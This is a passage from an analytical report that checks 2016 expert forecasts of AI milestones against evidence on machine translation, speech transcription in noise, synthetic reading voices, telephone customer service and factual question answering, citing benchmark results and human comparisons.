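Scores are not comparable between rows, because each language had different annotators. The human translations also varied in quality, since different agencies produced them. The Russian one was probably weak. Annotators scored it poorly, and it also got the lowest average rating when two language models graded the human translations. Gemini's lead of nearly 13 points in Russian therefore probably exaggerates how well it translates.

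Two further language pairs used MQM, where scores closer to zero are better. From English to Korean, the human translation scored −1.9 and Gemini −2.7, a statistical tie. From Japanese to Chinese, the human translation did better, −3.5 to −4.4. Everyone failed at the remaining pair, English to Maasai, a language of Kenya. Gemini scored 9.8 out of 100 and the human translation 9.6, and many systems wrote Swahili instead.

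### Czech, Chinese and Arabic

Machines did well with Czech. Eight systems scored higher than the human translator from Czech to German, although human translators had an advantage over the machines on speech from Czech because they first corrected the faulty transcripts against the videos. However, a single annotator graded all the English-to-Czech translations, and a different one may have graded all the Czech-to-German translations, since the organisers list only one annotator there too. Without a second opinion, one person's taste could account for some of the machines' lead.

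From English to Chinese, ten systems scored above the human translation. The best, a 14-billion-parameter model called Algharb, scored 88.4. The graders agreed with each other very little, but there were 39 of them, so a six-point lead over the human translation is unlikely to reflect one person's taste. The Japanese-to-Chinese result shows that performance also depends on the source language.

Arabic is the hardest of the three. The contest required Egyptian Arabic, which differs from Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in most writing. Systems often produced the formal variety instead, which probably explains some of the very low scores. GPT-4.1 mostly avoided this problem and finished only 1.5 points behind the professional. The three annotators' scores had a correlation of 0.96, so the ranking is fairly dependable. The scores probably understate how well machines handle Arabic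 in general, since a user who wants a newspaper article translated usually wants the formal variety.

The contest tested translation from English into Chinese and Arabic, but not into English. The survey's wording doesn't suggest a direction, and a person fluent in both languages could be asked to translate either way. Translating into English is generally easier for these models, which were trained on far more English than any other language.

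### Texts that still cause trouble

Speech was among the hardest material for the top systems to translate. From English to Chinese, the best system scored 83.7 on speech, 87.7 on news, 92.4 on social media and 98.3 on fiction. From English to Czech, social media was slightly harder (86.5) than speech (87.7), and fiction was again the easiest (96.1). Errors in the transcripts probably explain much of the difficulty with speech.

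The fiction scores need more caution. The English source was a story by an amateur writer on the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own, and the organisers had too few stories to select a difficult one. Kocmi and colleagues also warn that a translation can be free of errors and still lose the author's voice.

Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2024) compared published human translations of literature with those of language models in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* Students who marked errors under MQM, a standard scheme for assessing translations, preferred the human version to those of the best models in only about 42% of cases. Professional translators who gave each passage an overall score preferred the human version about 94% of the time. Error marking seems to miss much of what makes a literary translation good. But the human versions came from skilled literary translators, and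 an untrained bilingual person translating a novel might lose the author's voice as badly as the models did.

Extra tests in the 2025 contest showed that even the best systems had trouble with non-standard writing, specialist terms, complicated grammar and, in some languages, the gender of words. For most passages, at least one system produced a translation that scored 90 or more, but even the top system in a language often scored lower. These failures would matter a great deal to a publisher or a court, but they matter less in a comparison with an untrained person, who would also struggle with specialist terms and garbled transcripts.

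Teams translated the 2026 contest's texts in June and July, and the organisers presented the findings in November. However, the contest's design makes it less useful for comparing machines with people. The organisers planned to leave many language pairs without a human translation and encouraged translators to correct machine output instead of starting from scratch (WMT, 2026). In the contest's companion task on automatic grading, any references were to be machine translations that people had corrected, or that a program had selected and reviewed (WMT, 2026). Such references can't show how well a person translates unaided. The organisers also added instructions for the systems, such as using a glossary, writing formally or reproducing stretched spellings like "yuhuuuuuu".

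### The verdict on the main milestone

On a loose reading, GPT-4 met the milestone in March 2023, about 15 months before the forecast's 50% date. It translated most common kinds of text between many popular languages, and its total errors were comparable to a junior professional translator's. If Alexander's quick tests are sufficient evidence, ChatGPT met the milestone earlier, in November 2022, but the evidence for GPT-4 is much better.

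A strict reading requires one system to handle both awkward and clean texts in all three named languages. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, is the first system here whose results suggest it meets that standard. On WMT's difficult texts, it scored higher than the professional translator into Chinese, within two points of the professional into Egyptian Arabic, and within four into Czech. It seems very likely that an untrained bilingual person would have trailed the professionals by at least that much, though a direct test would be better evidence than this inference.

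April 2025 is about ten months after the forecast's 50% date. Under the one-year rule, the system shows that the task was feasible by April 2024, so the forecast was on time even on the strict reading. Machines still translate worse than professionals in Japanese, Estonian and Icelandic, but the milestone only requires them to translate as well as an untrained bilingual person.

### A new language from one book

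Experts surveyed in 2016 gave the second translation milestone an even chance of being reached by 2033. To reach it, a machine must translate a text from a newly discovered language into English as well as a team of experts could, using only one other document that exists in both languages. Grace and colleagues specified that every word in the text appears in that document and that the language is difficult.

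The nearest well-known test uses Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers in western New Guinea. Almost no Kalamang appears on the internet, so a language model can't have learned much of it in training. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer, Suzgun, Visser and colleagues (2023) gave models a linguist's grammar of the language, a bilingual word list and a few hundred translated sentences, then had them translate new sentences. For comparison, a person who had never studied Kalamang learned it from the same materials.

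The best models in that study scored 44.7 chrF from Kalamang to English and 45.8 from English to Kalamang. The human learner scored 51.6 and 57.0. The grammar was too long for those models to process all at once.

In February 2024, Google introduced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book. *Gemini 1.5*, Google's technical report (2024), found that the model translated from English to Kalamang about as well as the human learner. It was clearly worse from Kalamang to English, where graders gave it a little over four points out of six and the person about five and a half. The survey's milestone is for translation into English, though most coverage concentrated on the English-to-Kalamang result.

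In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models had learned to translate by reading a grammar and applying its rules. A grammar book explains how the language works and gives many example sentences with translations. They gave models either the explanations or the examples, and found that nearly all of the improvement in translation came from the examples. They found similar results for Nepali and Guarani, and an ordinary translation model trained on the example sentences did about as well as a language model with the book.

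This finding has mixed implications for the milestone. A bilingual document is essentially a collection of translated sentences, so a machine that gets little from grammatical explanations would lose little without them. But a team of experts would work out the grammar themselves and use it to interpret sentences unlike any in the document. The models in this study could make little use of the grammar even when a linguist had already worked it out.

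The Kalamang test also differs from the survey's task in other ways. It supplies a word list and a grammar, which nobody would have for a newly discovered language. It uses separate sentences instead of a continuous text. Most importantly, its human baseline is one learner, while the survey specified a team of experts. The survey's task is easier in one respect, because the document is guaranteed to contain every word needed.

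The milestone is not met on either reading. Even the loosest reasonable reading requires matching a team of experts, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had not matched a single learner in the relevant direction. The models of late 2026 are far stronger than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so this verdict may reflect the lack of a suitable test more than the limits of what a leading lab could do. The forecast date is still more than six years away.

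### A new language from subtitled films

Respondents gave the third translation milestone an even chance of being reached by mid-2026. The task is to translate speech in a language new to the machine, "given only unlimited films with subtitles in the new language". The machine may also train on other languages, with the kinds of data researchers used in 2016.

The wording doesn't make clear what the films contain. If both the speech and the subtitles are in the new language, the machine gets a transcript but no translation, and would have to work out what the words mean from the pictures and its knowledge of other languages. If the actors speak English and only the subtitles are in the new language, the machine gets translations but no speech in the language it must later understand. Perhaps the organisers meant films in the new language with English subtitles, which would be the most natural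 way to learn to translate speech, but they didn't write that. The wording also gives no standard of comparison, so a respondent could have had in mind anything from a rough gist to a professional interpretation.

Meta's work on Hokkien, a mainly spoken language of Taiwan and southern China, comes fairly close to the most natural version of the milestone. *Speech-to-Speech Translation for a Real-World Unwritten Language* (Chen, Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that translates between spoken Hokkien and English. Some of the material came from Hokkien television dramas with Chinese subtitles, but the team also paid people to produce translations and drew heavily on Mandarin, a related language with plenty of data. The milestone allows no material in the new language other than subtitled films.

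Google's Gemini team tried something closer to the version with subtitles in the same language. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro transcribed recordings of Kalamang and written material about the language, then had it transcribe new recordings. The share of wrong characters fell from 35% without this help to about 23%. However, the task did not require understanding the recordings, and the written material included translations, which the survey's condition would exclude.

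The milestone is not met on the strict reading, because neither system learned to translate speech from films alone. It is also not met on the loose reading, which counts any subtitled recordings as films and accepts a rough translation, because both projects relied on other material in the new language. This is only weak evidence that the task is infeasible. Few labs would attempt it as worded, because a lab that wants to translate a new language has no reason to ignore dictionaries, websites and bilingual speakers. Under the one-year rule, the forecast would still count as on time if a system met the milestone by mid-2027.

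## Can machines transcribe speech, read aloud and answer a bank's calls as well as people?

Three of the milestones involve speech. Respondents gave even odds that machines would match people at transcription by spring 2024, at telephone banking by late summer 2024 and at reading aloud by mid-2025. Transcription is the easiest to judge, because researchers can give a person and a machine the same recording and count the mistakes.

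Grace and colleagues asked when a machine could match a typical human at transcribing speakers with varied accents in noisy places. Most scores companies quote omit the accents, the noise or the comparison with a typical human, and some omit all three.

### Counting wrong words

The usual measure is the word error rate. It is the smallest number of corrections that would turn the machine's transcript into the right one, divided by the number of words actually spoken. If *S* is the number of wrong words, *D* the number of missing words, *I* the number of extra words and *N* the number of words spoken, then

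$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Suppose someone says "please move the meeting with Priya to Thursday at nine", and the machine writes "so please move the meeting with prayer to Thursday nine". It added "so", turned "Priya" into "prayer" and dropped "at". That makes three errors in ten words, or 30%. All three count equally, although only "prayer" would confuse a reader.

The rate can also exceed 100%, because a transcript can contain any number of extra words. *Too Good to Be True* (De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) reports a case in which Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, got stuck repeating itself and made more than 21 errors for every word spoken.

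What counts as a correct transcript depends partly on the transcriber's style, since one transcriber keeps every false start and another removes them. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (2024) compared four human transcripts of the same recordings of African American English and found that any two differed by 10–20%. A machine could therefore recognize every word correctly and still score poorly against one of those transcripts.

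### Telephone calls and audiobooks

In October 2016, less than four months after the survey closed, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had matched professional transcribers on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations on which IBM had set a record that April. The system and the professionals each got about 5.9% of the words wrong. IBM's researchers measured human performance again and reported in March 2017 that careful transcribers could reach an error rate of 5.1%, slightly better than the 5.5% of IBM's new system. On CallHome, a harder set of calls between friends and relatives, people got 6.8% of the words wrong and IBM's system got 10.3% wrong. Microsoft's system reached 5.1% on Switchboard in August 2017.

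Neither company's result is much evidence of whether the milestone was met. The callers were mostly American, each spoke into their own handset, and there was little background noise. Engineers had also spent years tuning their systems to these calls.

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, shows how misleading a single test set can be. It compares Whisper with wav2vec 2.0, an earlier recogniser from Meta that learned to transcribe from LibriSpeech, a collection of clearly read audiobooks. Whisper trained on 680,000 hours of varied audio, which included none of the training data that accompanies the test sets. The table gives word error rates for five of the 14 test sets in the comparison.

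| Test set | Kind of speech | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean part | Audiobooks | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Switchboard | Telephone calls | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| CORAAL | Interviews with African American speakers | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| CHiME-6 | Dinner parties | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| AMI, one distant microphone | Meetings | 67.6% | 36.4% |

The two systems appear equally good at transcribing audiobooks, but on speech recorded at a dinner party, one gets two-thirds of the words wrong and the other a quarter. Whisper's error rate on Switchboard is more than twice that of the 2017 record-setting systems, although Whisper is far more versatile. Differences in scoring may explain part of that gap, but the record-setting systems had also trained on calls like the ones in the test.

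### Whisper against professionals

OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022. To compare it with people, its developers sent 25 recordings of broadcasts, telephone and internet calls, and meetings to five professional transcription services. Four used only human transcribers and beat Whisper by a fraction of a percentage point. The fifth, which gave its transcribers computer assistance, beat Whisper by 1.15 percentage points.

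Levermore relied on this comparison in February 2023, when he marked the milestone as met. He reasoned that if Whisper was nearly as good as professional transcriptionists, it was very likely as good as a typical human. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a magazine article from later that year, also dated the achievement to 2022. Alexander was the reader who had compared machines with the best human transcriptionists until Levermore corrected him.

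They paid less attention to the noise. Alexander's published table describes the milestone as transcribing "in a variety of accents" and leaves out the noisy environment. Another reader in the same discussion had tried Whisper on clear and noisy recordings. On a clear recording of a talk, it correctly transcribed "Hyderabad" where YouTube's captions had "hyper bus and". On a noisy clip with several accents, it did worse than the reader thought a typical person would, and the reader would have marked the milestone as unmet. One clip is very little evidence, but it did test the noisy conditions that the milestone specifies.

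### The same noise for people and machines

Better tests followed, which measure noise by the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the speech and the noise are equally powerful, at +10 dB the speech is ten times as powerful as the noise, and at −10 dB the noise is ten times as powerful as the speech.

Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, played sentences to native British listeners and to several speech recognition systems. Some sentences had static-like noise in the background and others had pub noise, and the speakers wore face masks in some recordings. People beat every system except the largest version of Whisper, which beat them in every condition except pub noise. In pub noise it matched them, according to the University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*. The sentences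 had no surrounding context, and each word was hard to predict from the ones before it, so Whisper can't have done this well by guessing alone.

De Oliveira and colleagues found a much larger lead for the machines. They had 20 people transcribe English clips averaging 11 seconds, with background noise recorded in places such as cafés and bars. The noise ranged from slightly louder than the speaker to ten times weaker. Participants could pause and replay each clip. The table gives word accuracy, which is 100% minus the word error rate, and each system's release year.

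| Listener or system | Clean speech | Noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% |
| QuartzNet (2019) | 94.6% | 58.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 (2020) | 96.1% | 70.2% |
| Whisper base, multilingual (2022) | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Whisper large-v3 turbo (2024) | 98.1% | 94.1% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% |

The systems from 2019 and 2020 were about as good as people at transcribing clean speech but far worse at transcribing speech in noise. By 2022 a small version of Whisper had caught up, and the two newest systems made fewer than half as many errors as the human listeners.

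The comparison favours the machines somewhat. Participants marked speech they couldn't make out as incomprehensible, which counts as an error, while a machine that guesses will sometimes be right. The participants also came from "diverse backgrounds", and any who were not native speakers of English would have lowered the human score. Still, every participant got more than 90% of the words right on the clean clips, and the machines could lose some of their nine-point lead in a fairer comparison and remain ahead.

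Speech recognisers do best in English, because companies have so much English audio to train them on. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* (Aldholmi, 2026) tested people and two recognisers on 40 Arabic sentences, with the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft in the background. The listeners were 20 students with normal sight and hearing, ten blind people with normal hearing, and ten people with hearing loss who took off their hearing aids. All could replay a sentence as often as they liked. The table gives the percentage of words each group and each recogniser got right.

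| Listener or system | +10 dB | +5 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind listeners | 98% | 95% | 90% | 85% |
| Sighted listeners | 95% | 88% | 75% | 60% |
| Whisper | 94% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| TurboScribe | 92% | 82% | 65% | 50% |
| Listeners with hearing loss | 80% | 65% | 45% | 25% |

Whisper did slightly worse than the sighted students at every noise level, but the difference was not statistically significant. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because a separate breakdown gives the sighted listeners error rates of 32% on commands and 18% on questions in the loudest noise, which can't average to the 40% in the overall results. The blind listeners did far better than either machine, but this doesn't affect the milestone because they are not typical listeners.

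### Where people still win

Other comparisons favour people. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* describes modern recognisers as ranging from normal to "mildly impaired" when judged as human listeners. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a test in which people and a recogniser listened for New Jersey licence plate numbers in badly degraded emergency-radio audio, and people did best. The recogniser may have struggled because a licence plate has no surrounding sentence to help it work out a missing letter. The developers had also not yet trained it for the task.

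Noever and McKee (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox*, reported a much bigger human lead on clips resembling audio CAPTCHAs, the distorted recordings that websites use to keep out automated programs. OpenAI's GPT-4 audio model solved nine of 131 (6.9%), while people averaged 52%. This evidence is weak because there were only nine volunteers, whose scores ranged from 30% to 83%, and the versions of Whisper named in the results were mostly the smallest ones. The paper also describes human performance as "near-perfect" overall, which is hard to reconcile with 52%. Some clips contained reversed speech or spliced syllables, which people rarely hear in a noisy room.

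Several people talking at once is a more realistic difficulty. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) reports that a commercial system left out nearly 40% of the words when speakers in English meetings overlapped. It usually followed one voice and recovered only about 18% of what the other person said. Overlaps made up 3.2% of the meeting audio, so a person reading the transcript might not notice the missing words. In *A Cocktail-Party Benchmark* (Nguyen, Zmolikova and colleagues, 2025), groups held separate conversations in the same room, and systems given only the audio had word error rates above 100%. Adding video of the speakers cut errors by about half. People at a party can follow one conversation, but they have two ears and can see who is talking. They would find it much harder to transcribe every voice from a single recording.

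### Accents and invented words

Few of these experiments combined noise with unfamiliar accents, as the milestone does. The closest is *Automatic recognition of second language speech in noise*, a 2024 study that compared four speech recognisers with human listeners on English spoken by second-language speakers. Whisper was at least as accurate as the people, though Aldholmi, summarising the study, reports that this held only in milder noise.

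Speech recognisers also make errors with native speakers who have less common accents. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, ran a leading open-source recogniser on recordings of 13 men with non-standard British accents and found errors in about 10% of the transcripts' content. Most errors replaced a word, often a verb or a name, with a similar-sounding one. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) found that recognisers got words wrong more often when speakers simplified a group of consonants or said "-in" for "-ing", both common features of that dialect.

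Because of these gaps, a company that uses such a system to screen callers or job applicants could treat people unfairly if the system transcribes their speech badly. But the gaps don't show that a typical human would do better. Human transcribers of African American English differed from one another by 10–20%, and Whisper's 16.2% error rate on interviews in that dialect falls within that range. People also find unfamiliar accents hard to understand.

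People and Whisper differ more in the kind of errors they make than in the number. In noise, people tend to write down fragments of what they caught. Whisper tends to write a complete, grammatical sentence and fill the gaps with wrong information, according to the University of Zurich. De Oliveira and colleagues likewise found that Whisper models left out the fewest words and added the most in heavy noise. Word error rate counts an invented word and a missing one equally, but a doctor or a judge reading the transcript would much rather have a gap than an invented word.

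The newest dictation systems make few errors in ordinary conditions. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports error rates of 0.8–2.5% on normal speech for every system tested. When the speakers whispered, four of the systems left out 26–32% of the words, while the rest left out at most 3%. Most of the omissions by Qwen, one of the four, came from a separate program that checks the audio for speech before the recogniser processes it. Relaxing that program's settings cut Qwen's missing words from 32.2% to 5.7%. A product can therefore perform poorly because of how someone set it up, whereas the survey asked what a leading lab could build.

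### The verdict on transcription

On the loose reading, Whisper met the milestone in September 2022, about 18 months before the forecast's 50% date. Its accuracy was close to that of professional transcribers on a mix of ordinary recordings, and a typical human is easier to match than a professional.

The strict reading requires a test that combines accents with natural background noise and measures how well people do rather than guessing. No single experiment here meets all these conditions. Whisper large-v3 turbo, from October 2024, is the first system whose lead over people in café noise looks large enough to hold up with a harder set of accents. It appeared six months after the 50% date, so the forecast was on time under the one-year rule. The true date may be earlier, since OpenAI made the turbo model by trimming down a model it had released in November 2023. A judge who thinks a noisy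 environment must include several people talking over each other could reasonably say the milestone is still unmet.

### Reading aloud

The reading milestone requires a machine to turn a written passage into a recording that an expert listener can't tell from a voice actor's. Levermore and Alexander both marked it unmet in 2023.

Machines had come close to human readers on single sentences well before that. In December 2017, Google researchers reported that listeners rated their Tacotron 2 system 4.53 out of 5 for naturalness and professional recordings 4.58. In 2022, Microsoft researchers found no significant difference when judges compared sentences from their NaturalSpeech system with a human reader's. But that reader was an audiobook volunteer, not a voice actor, and it is easier for a machine to score well on naturalness than to fool listeners who are trying to tell it from a person.

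In 2025, Nadine Lavan of Queen Mary University of London and colleagues tested more directly whether people can tell synthetic voices from human ones. Listeners heard short clips and judged 62% of the real voices to be human, along with 58% of the clones, which are synthetic voices modelled on a particular person. They judged 41% of the synthetic voices that weren't modelled on anyone in particular to be human.

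The listeners were members of the public. A sound engineer or casting director might notice an odd breath or a repeated intonation that these listeners missed, especially over several minutes of a story with dialogue. Short clips are also unlikely to reveal errors that come from misunderstanding the plot, such as stressing the wrong word.

The cloned voices of 2025 probably met the milestone, roughly when respondents expected, if a short and plain passage is enough. This judgment is generous because it assumes that an expert would do little better than the public on such clips. If the voice must fool experts over a long and expressive passage, these tests can't show that the milestone was met.

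### Answering a bank's calls

The banking milestone requires a machine to serve callers as well as human operators "without annoying customers more than humans". Grace and colleagues included one-off tasks, such as ordering a replacement card or explaining part of the bank's website. The system therefore has to understand the caller, follow the bank's rules and change the right records.

Benchmarks best cover the middle of that list. In June 2024, Sierra, a company that sells customer-service software, released τ-bench, in which a language model plays a customer and the system being tested must solve the customer's problem without breaking company policy. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, completed fewer than half of the tasks. When it tried each retail task eight times, it succeeded every time on fewer than a quarter of them. A bank could hardly use an operator that unreliable. Models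 improved quickly, and in August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 completed 96.7% of the telecoms tasks in the benchmark's successor. The customers in these tests are simulated and communicate in writing, so the scores don't measure how well a system handles accents, bad lines or annoyed callers.

Companies' decisions are a poor substitute for such tests. In February 2024 the payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents and satisfying customers as well as people did. In 2025 its chief executive said the company had put too much weight on cost, quality had suffered, and it was hiring people again. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia is a more relevant case because it used a voice system on its telephone lines. In July 2025 it announced 45 job cuts, saying the system had reduced the number of calls. The staff union replied that calls were increasing,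 and in August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts.

Both reversals show that these firms overestimated the systems they had. They don't show what the best lab could have built, since a bank may buy a cheap product, connect it badly to its records or misjudge how many calls will come in. Adoption is equally weak evidence that a system works as well as people, because a firm may accept worse service if it costs much less.

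The milestone is not met on either reading, because neither the benchmarks nor these companies' experiences show a telephone system matching human operators with the same kinds of callers. This verdict is weaker evidence about feasibility than the one on transcription. By late 2025, recognisers could transcribe callers' speech well, synthetic voices were hard to spot in short clips, and language models could complete most of the simulated tasks. A leading lab could well have combined these into a good telephone banker within a year. Under the one-year rule, the forecast would count as on time only if somebody had publicly shown such a system by late summer 2025.

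## Can machines answer factual questions better than an expert with internet access?

Three of the survey's milestones cover factual questions on any subject, and AI Impacts gives examples of each. The factoid milestone is for questions with short answers, such as "What is the poisonous substance in Oleander plants?" The open-ended milestone is for questions that need some explanation, such as "When does home insurance cover roof replacement?" In both cases the questions must be easy to google, and the machine must beat an expert on the topic who can also search. The third milestone requires only "good answers" to factual questions with no definite correct answer, such as "What causes the demographic transition?" (the fall in death rates and then birth rates as countries develop).

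The aggregate forecast of Grace and colleagues gives machines a 50% chance of meeting the survey's standard for factoid questions by late summer 2023, for open-ended questions by spring 2026 and for questions without definite answers by mid-2026.

### A hard standard for easy questions

An expert with a search engine will get nearly every easily googled question right, which leaves a machine little room to do better. Suppose the expert is right 98% of the time and the machine 99%. If they answered separate sets of questions, each set would need about 2,300 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

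Mistakes in the answer key could easily outweigh a difference that small. Another of the survey's example questions is how many species of lizard live in Great Britain. Three are native, but people have introduced others, so an expert who counted them all would lose marks if the answer in the key was three.

It is also unclear what makes an answer better. If only accuracy matters, the machine has to make fewer mistakes than someone who makes almost none. If speed matters too, a machine that is about as accurate wins easily, because it answers in seconds. Both milestones cover "any" question, so a strict judge could fail a system that does well on plants and history but badly on this week's news. Both also require the machine to find its answers on the internet. As with the Python milestone, it's debatable whether a model that learned the answer from web pages during training meets that condition.

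"Good answers" is a much lower standard, since it doesn't require beating a human, but respondents expected machines to take almost three years longer to reach it than to beat experts at factoids. Perhaps they thought that summarising a debate, unlike looking up a fact, takes judgement.

### Trivia from memory

GPT-3 had no access to the internet. In 2020 OpenAI tested it on TriviaQA, a set of questions from trivia websites, without giving it any documents or training it on the question set. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that it got 64.3% right from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one worked example and 71.2% with several.

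Some of that success may have come from memorizing the test. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) points out that GPT-3's training text could have included most of TriviaQA's test questions and answers. On two other question sets, GPT-3 did worse than T5, an earlier model from Google. An expert who could look things up would probably have beaten GPT-3 comfortably on all three.

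### WebGPT against human searchers

OpenAI's next experiment came much closer to the survey's test. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step, the model received the question, part of the current page and a summary of its actions so far. It then issued a command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. After at most 100 commands, it wrote an answer based on the quoted passages, which it listed as references.

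The researchers paid contractors to answer questions with the same browser. Most questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate about 6,000 of the contractors' searches. Contractors also compared about 21,500 pairs of model-written answers, and the researchers used most of these comparisons to train another model to predict which answer people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT researched and wrote 64 answers to each question, then used the one with the highest predicted rating. To prevent copying, the researchers blocked Reddit, Quora and any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question.

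On new questions, raters preferred WebGPT's answer to a contractor's 56% of the time, with ties counting as half. In a separate comparison, new raters preferred WebGPT's answer to the forum's top-voted answer 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues consider the 56% more meaningful, because many forum answers were written with little effort and their style made them easy to tell from WebGPT's.

WebGPT did slightly better than educated people who had the same tools and spent about 15 minutes on each question. That falls short of beating an expert, because the contractors usually had a degree, but not necessarily in anything related to the question. Each wrote a single answer, while WebGPT had 64 attempts. Raters judged whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported each claim, and didn't have to research whether it was true. Nakano and colleagues warn that this rewards a model for choosing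 references that look convincing, even if they don't fairly represent the evidence.

WebGPT also did worse than people on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. When asked whether dreaming of doing something and making a wish will bring success, it answered that thought alone can make a wish come true.

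Search improved GPT-3's trivia answers less than one might expect. After training on 256 TriviaQA questions to learn the answer format, GPT-3 scored 58.7% on the test alone and 69.5% when given WebGPT's research. The browser blocked trivia websites and the scoring accepted only exact matches, so the second figure probably understates how often the system found the answer.

### The verdict of February 2023

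Levermore marked all three milestones as met in February 2023. Alexander agreed and dated all three to 2022, apparently crediting ChatGPT.

ChatGPT couldn't search the web in February 2023, so it qualifies only if knowledge from training counts as information found on the internet. Microsoft began offering a Bing chatbot that could search the web that month, but it was too new for anyone to have compared it with experts. WebGPT was the best evidence available, but the people it was compared with weren't experts.

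Stronger evidence for the open-ended milestone appeared in April 2023. John Ayers of the University of California San Diego and colleagues gave ChatGPT 195 medical questions that doctors had answered on a Reddit forum. Health professionals, who weren't told which answers were which, preferred ChatGPT's about 79% of the time. The doctors were experts with internet access, as the milestone requires. However, they were volunteers writing brief replies, and ChatGPT wrote about four times as much. The health professionals rated overall quality instead of checking each claim for accuracy.

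The verdict that machines can beat an expert at factual questions looks premature. In October 2024 OpenAI released SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly at least once in several attempts. GPT-4o, a much better model than the ChatGPT of 2022, got only 38% right without search. When OpenAI had a person with internet access answer a sample of the questions, about 94% of the answers matched the key. Selecting questions that GPT-4 had missed put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, but the person's score shows that most of the answers could be found online.

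### What search adds

Web search closed most of that gap. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 90% on SimpleQA when it could search the web, and in September the Chinese company DeepSeek reported 97% for one of its models. OpenAI had estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions were flawed, so 97% is about the highest score a model could get without seeing the answer key. The questions and answers are public, so a model that searches the web could find that key.

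Other tests also show that search helps. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a new language model, found that a smaller model with search did much better on short factual questions than a larger one without it. It also notes that knowing a subject helps a model decide what to search for, an advantage human experts also have. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested models on facts that change over time and found that search raised accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points.

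Models can still use search badly, answering from the snippets on a results page when a careful expert would open the linked page. *Retrieved but Not Read* also examined 262 answers to sports questions that models based only on snippets, and 20% were out of date. When the models cited a page they had opened, only one answer in 48 was out of date.

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested five fast or inexpensive models on two sets of questions. On questions covered by their training, all five scored between 98.5% and 99.5% without searching. On the other set, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast reached 83% with search, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 59%, and the other two gained little or nothing from search. A perfect score on that set was impossible because some questions referred to an unnamed article and others had wrong or outdated answer keys.

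Benchmarks for search tend to avoid the kind of question the survey described. For example, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses questions that are about obscure subjects or require several linked facts, because a model is less likely to know those answers already. A model that scores 83% on hard questions could still answer easy ones almost perfectly.

Machines also have more room to outperform people on hard questions. In April 2025 OpenAI tested Deep Research, an agent that runs many searches before it answers, on questions designed so that the answers would be extremely hard to find. It solved about 52%. People who could give up after two hours solved 29%, though they weren't experts on the topics and weren't allowed to use chatbots.

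A 2024 test by FutureHouse, a non-profit research lab, did use experts. Its agent, PaperQA2, and a group of trained biologists with full internet access answered multiple-choice questions about details in biology papers. When PaperQA2 gave an answer, it was right about 85% of the time, compared with 74% for the biologists. But it declined to answer more often than the biologists did, and each side got about two-thirds of all the questions right. The answers were much harder to look up than the answers to the survey's questions.

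### The broadcasters' audit

AI looks much better on tests with answer keys than it did when journalists checked its answers about the news. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised one of the largest such audits. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from what audiences search for, and the organisers didn't choose them to be difficult. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had written them.

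They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing faults, such as a missing source or a citation that didn't support the claim, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. Twenty per cent had significant problems with accuracy, including misquotations, and 14% lacked important context. Gemini's sourcing was especially poor, but all four assistants had similar rates of serious inaccuracy, between 18% and 22%.

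Some of the mistakes were on the kind of question that the factoid milestone describes. When broadcasters asked "Who is the Pope?" in late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each answered "Francis" to at least one of them. Francis had died in April, as an expert with a search engine would have found. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer that named him as Pope.

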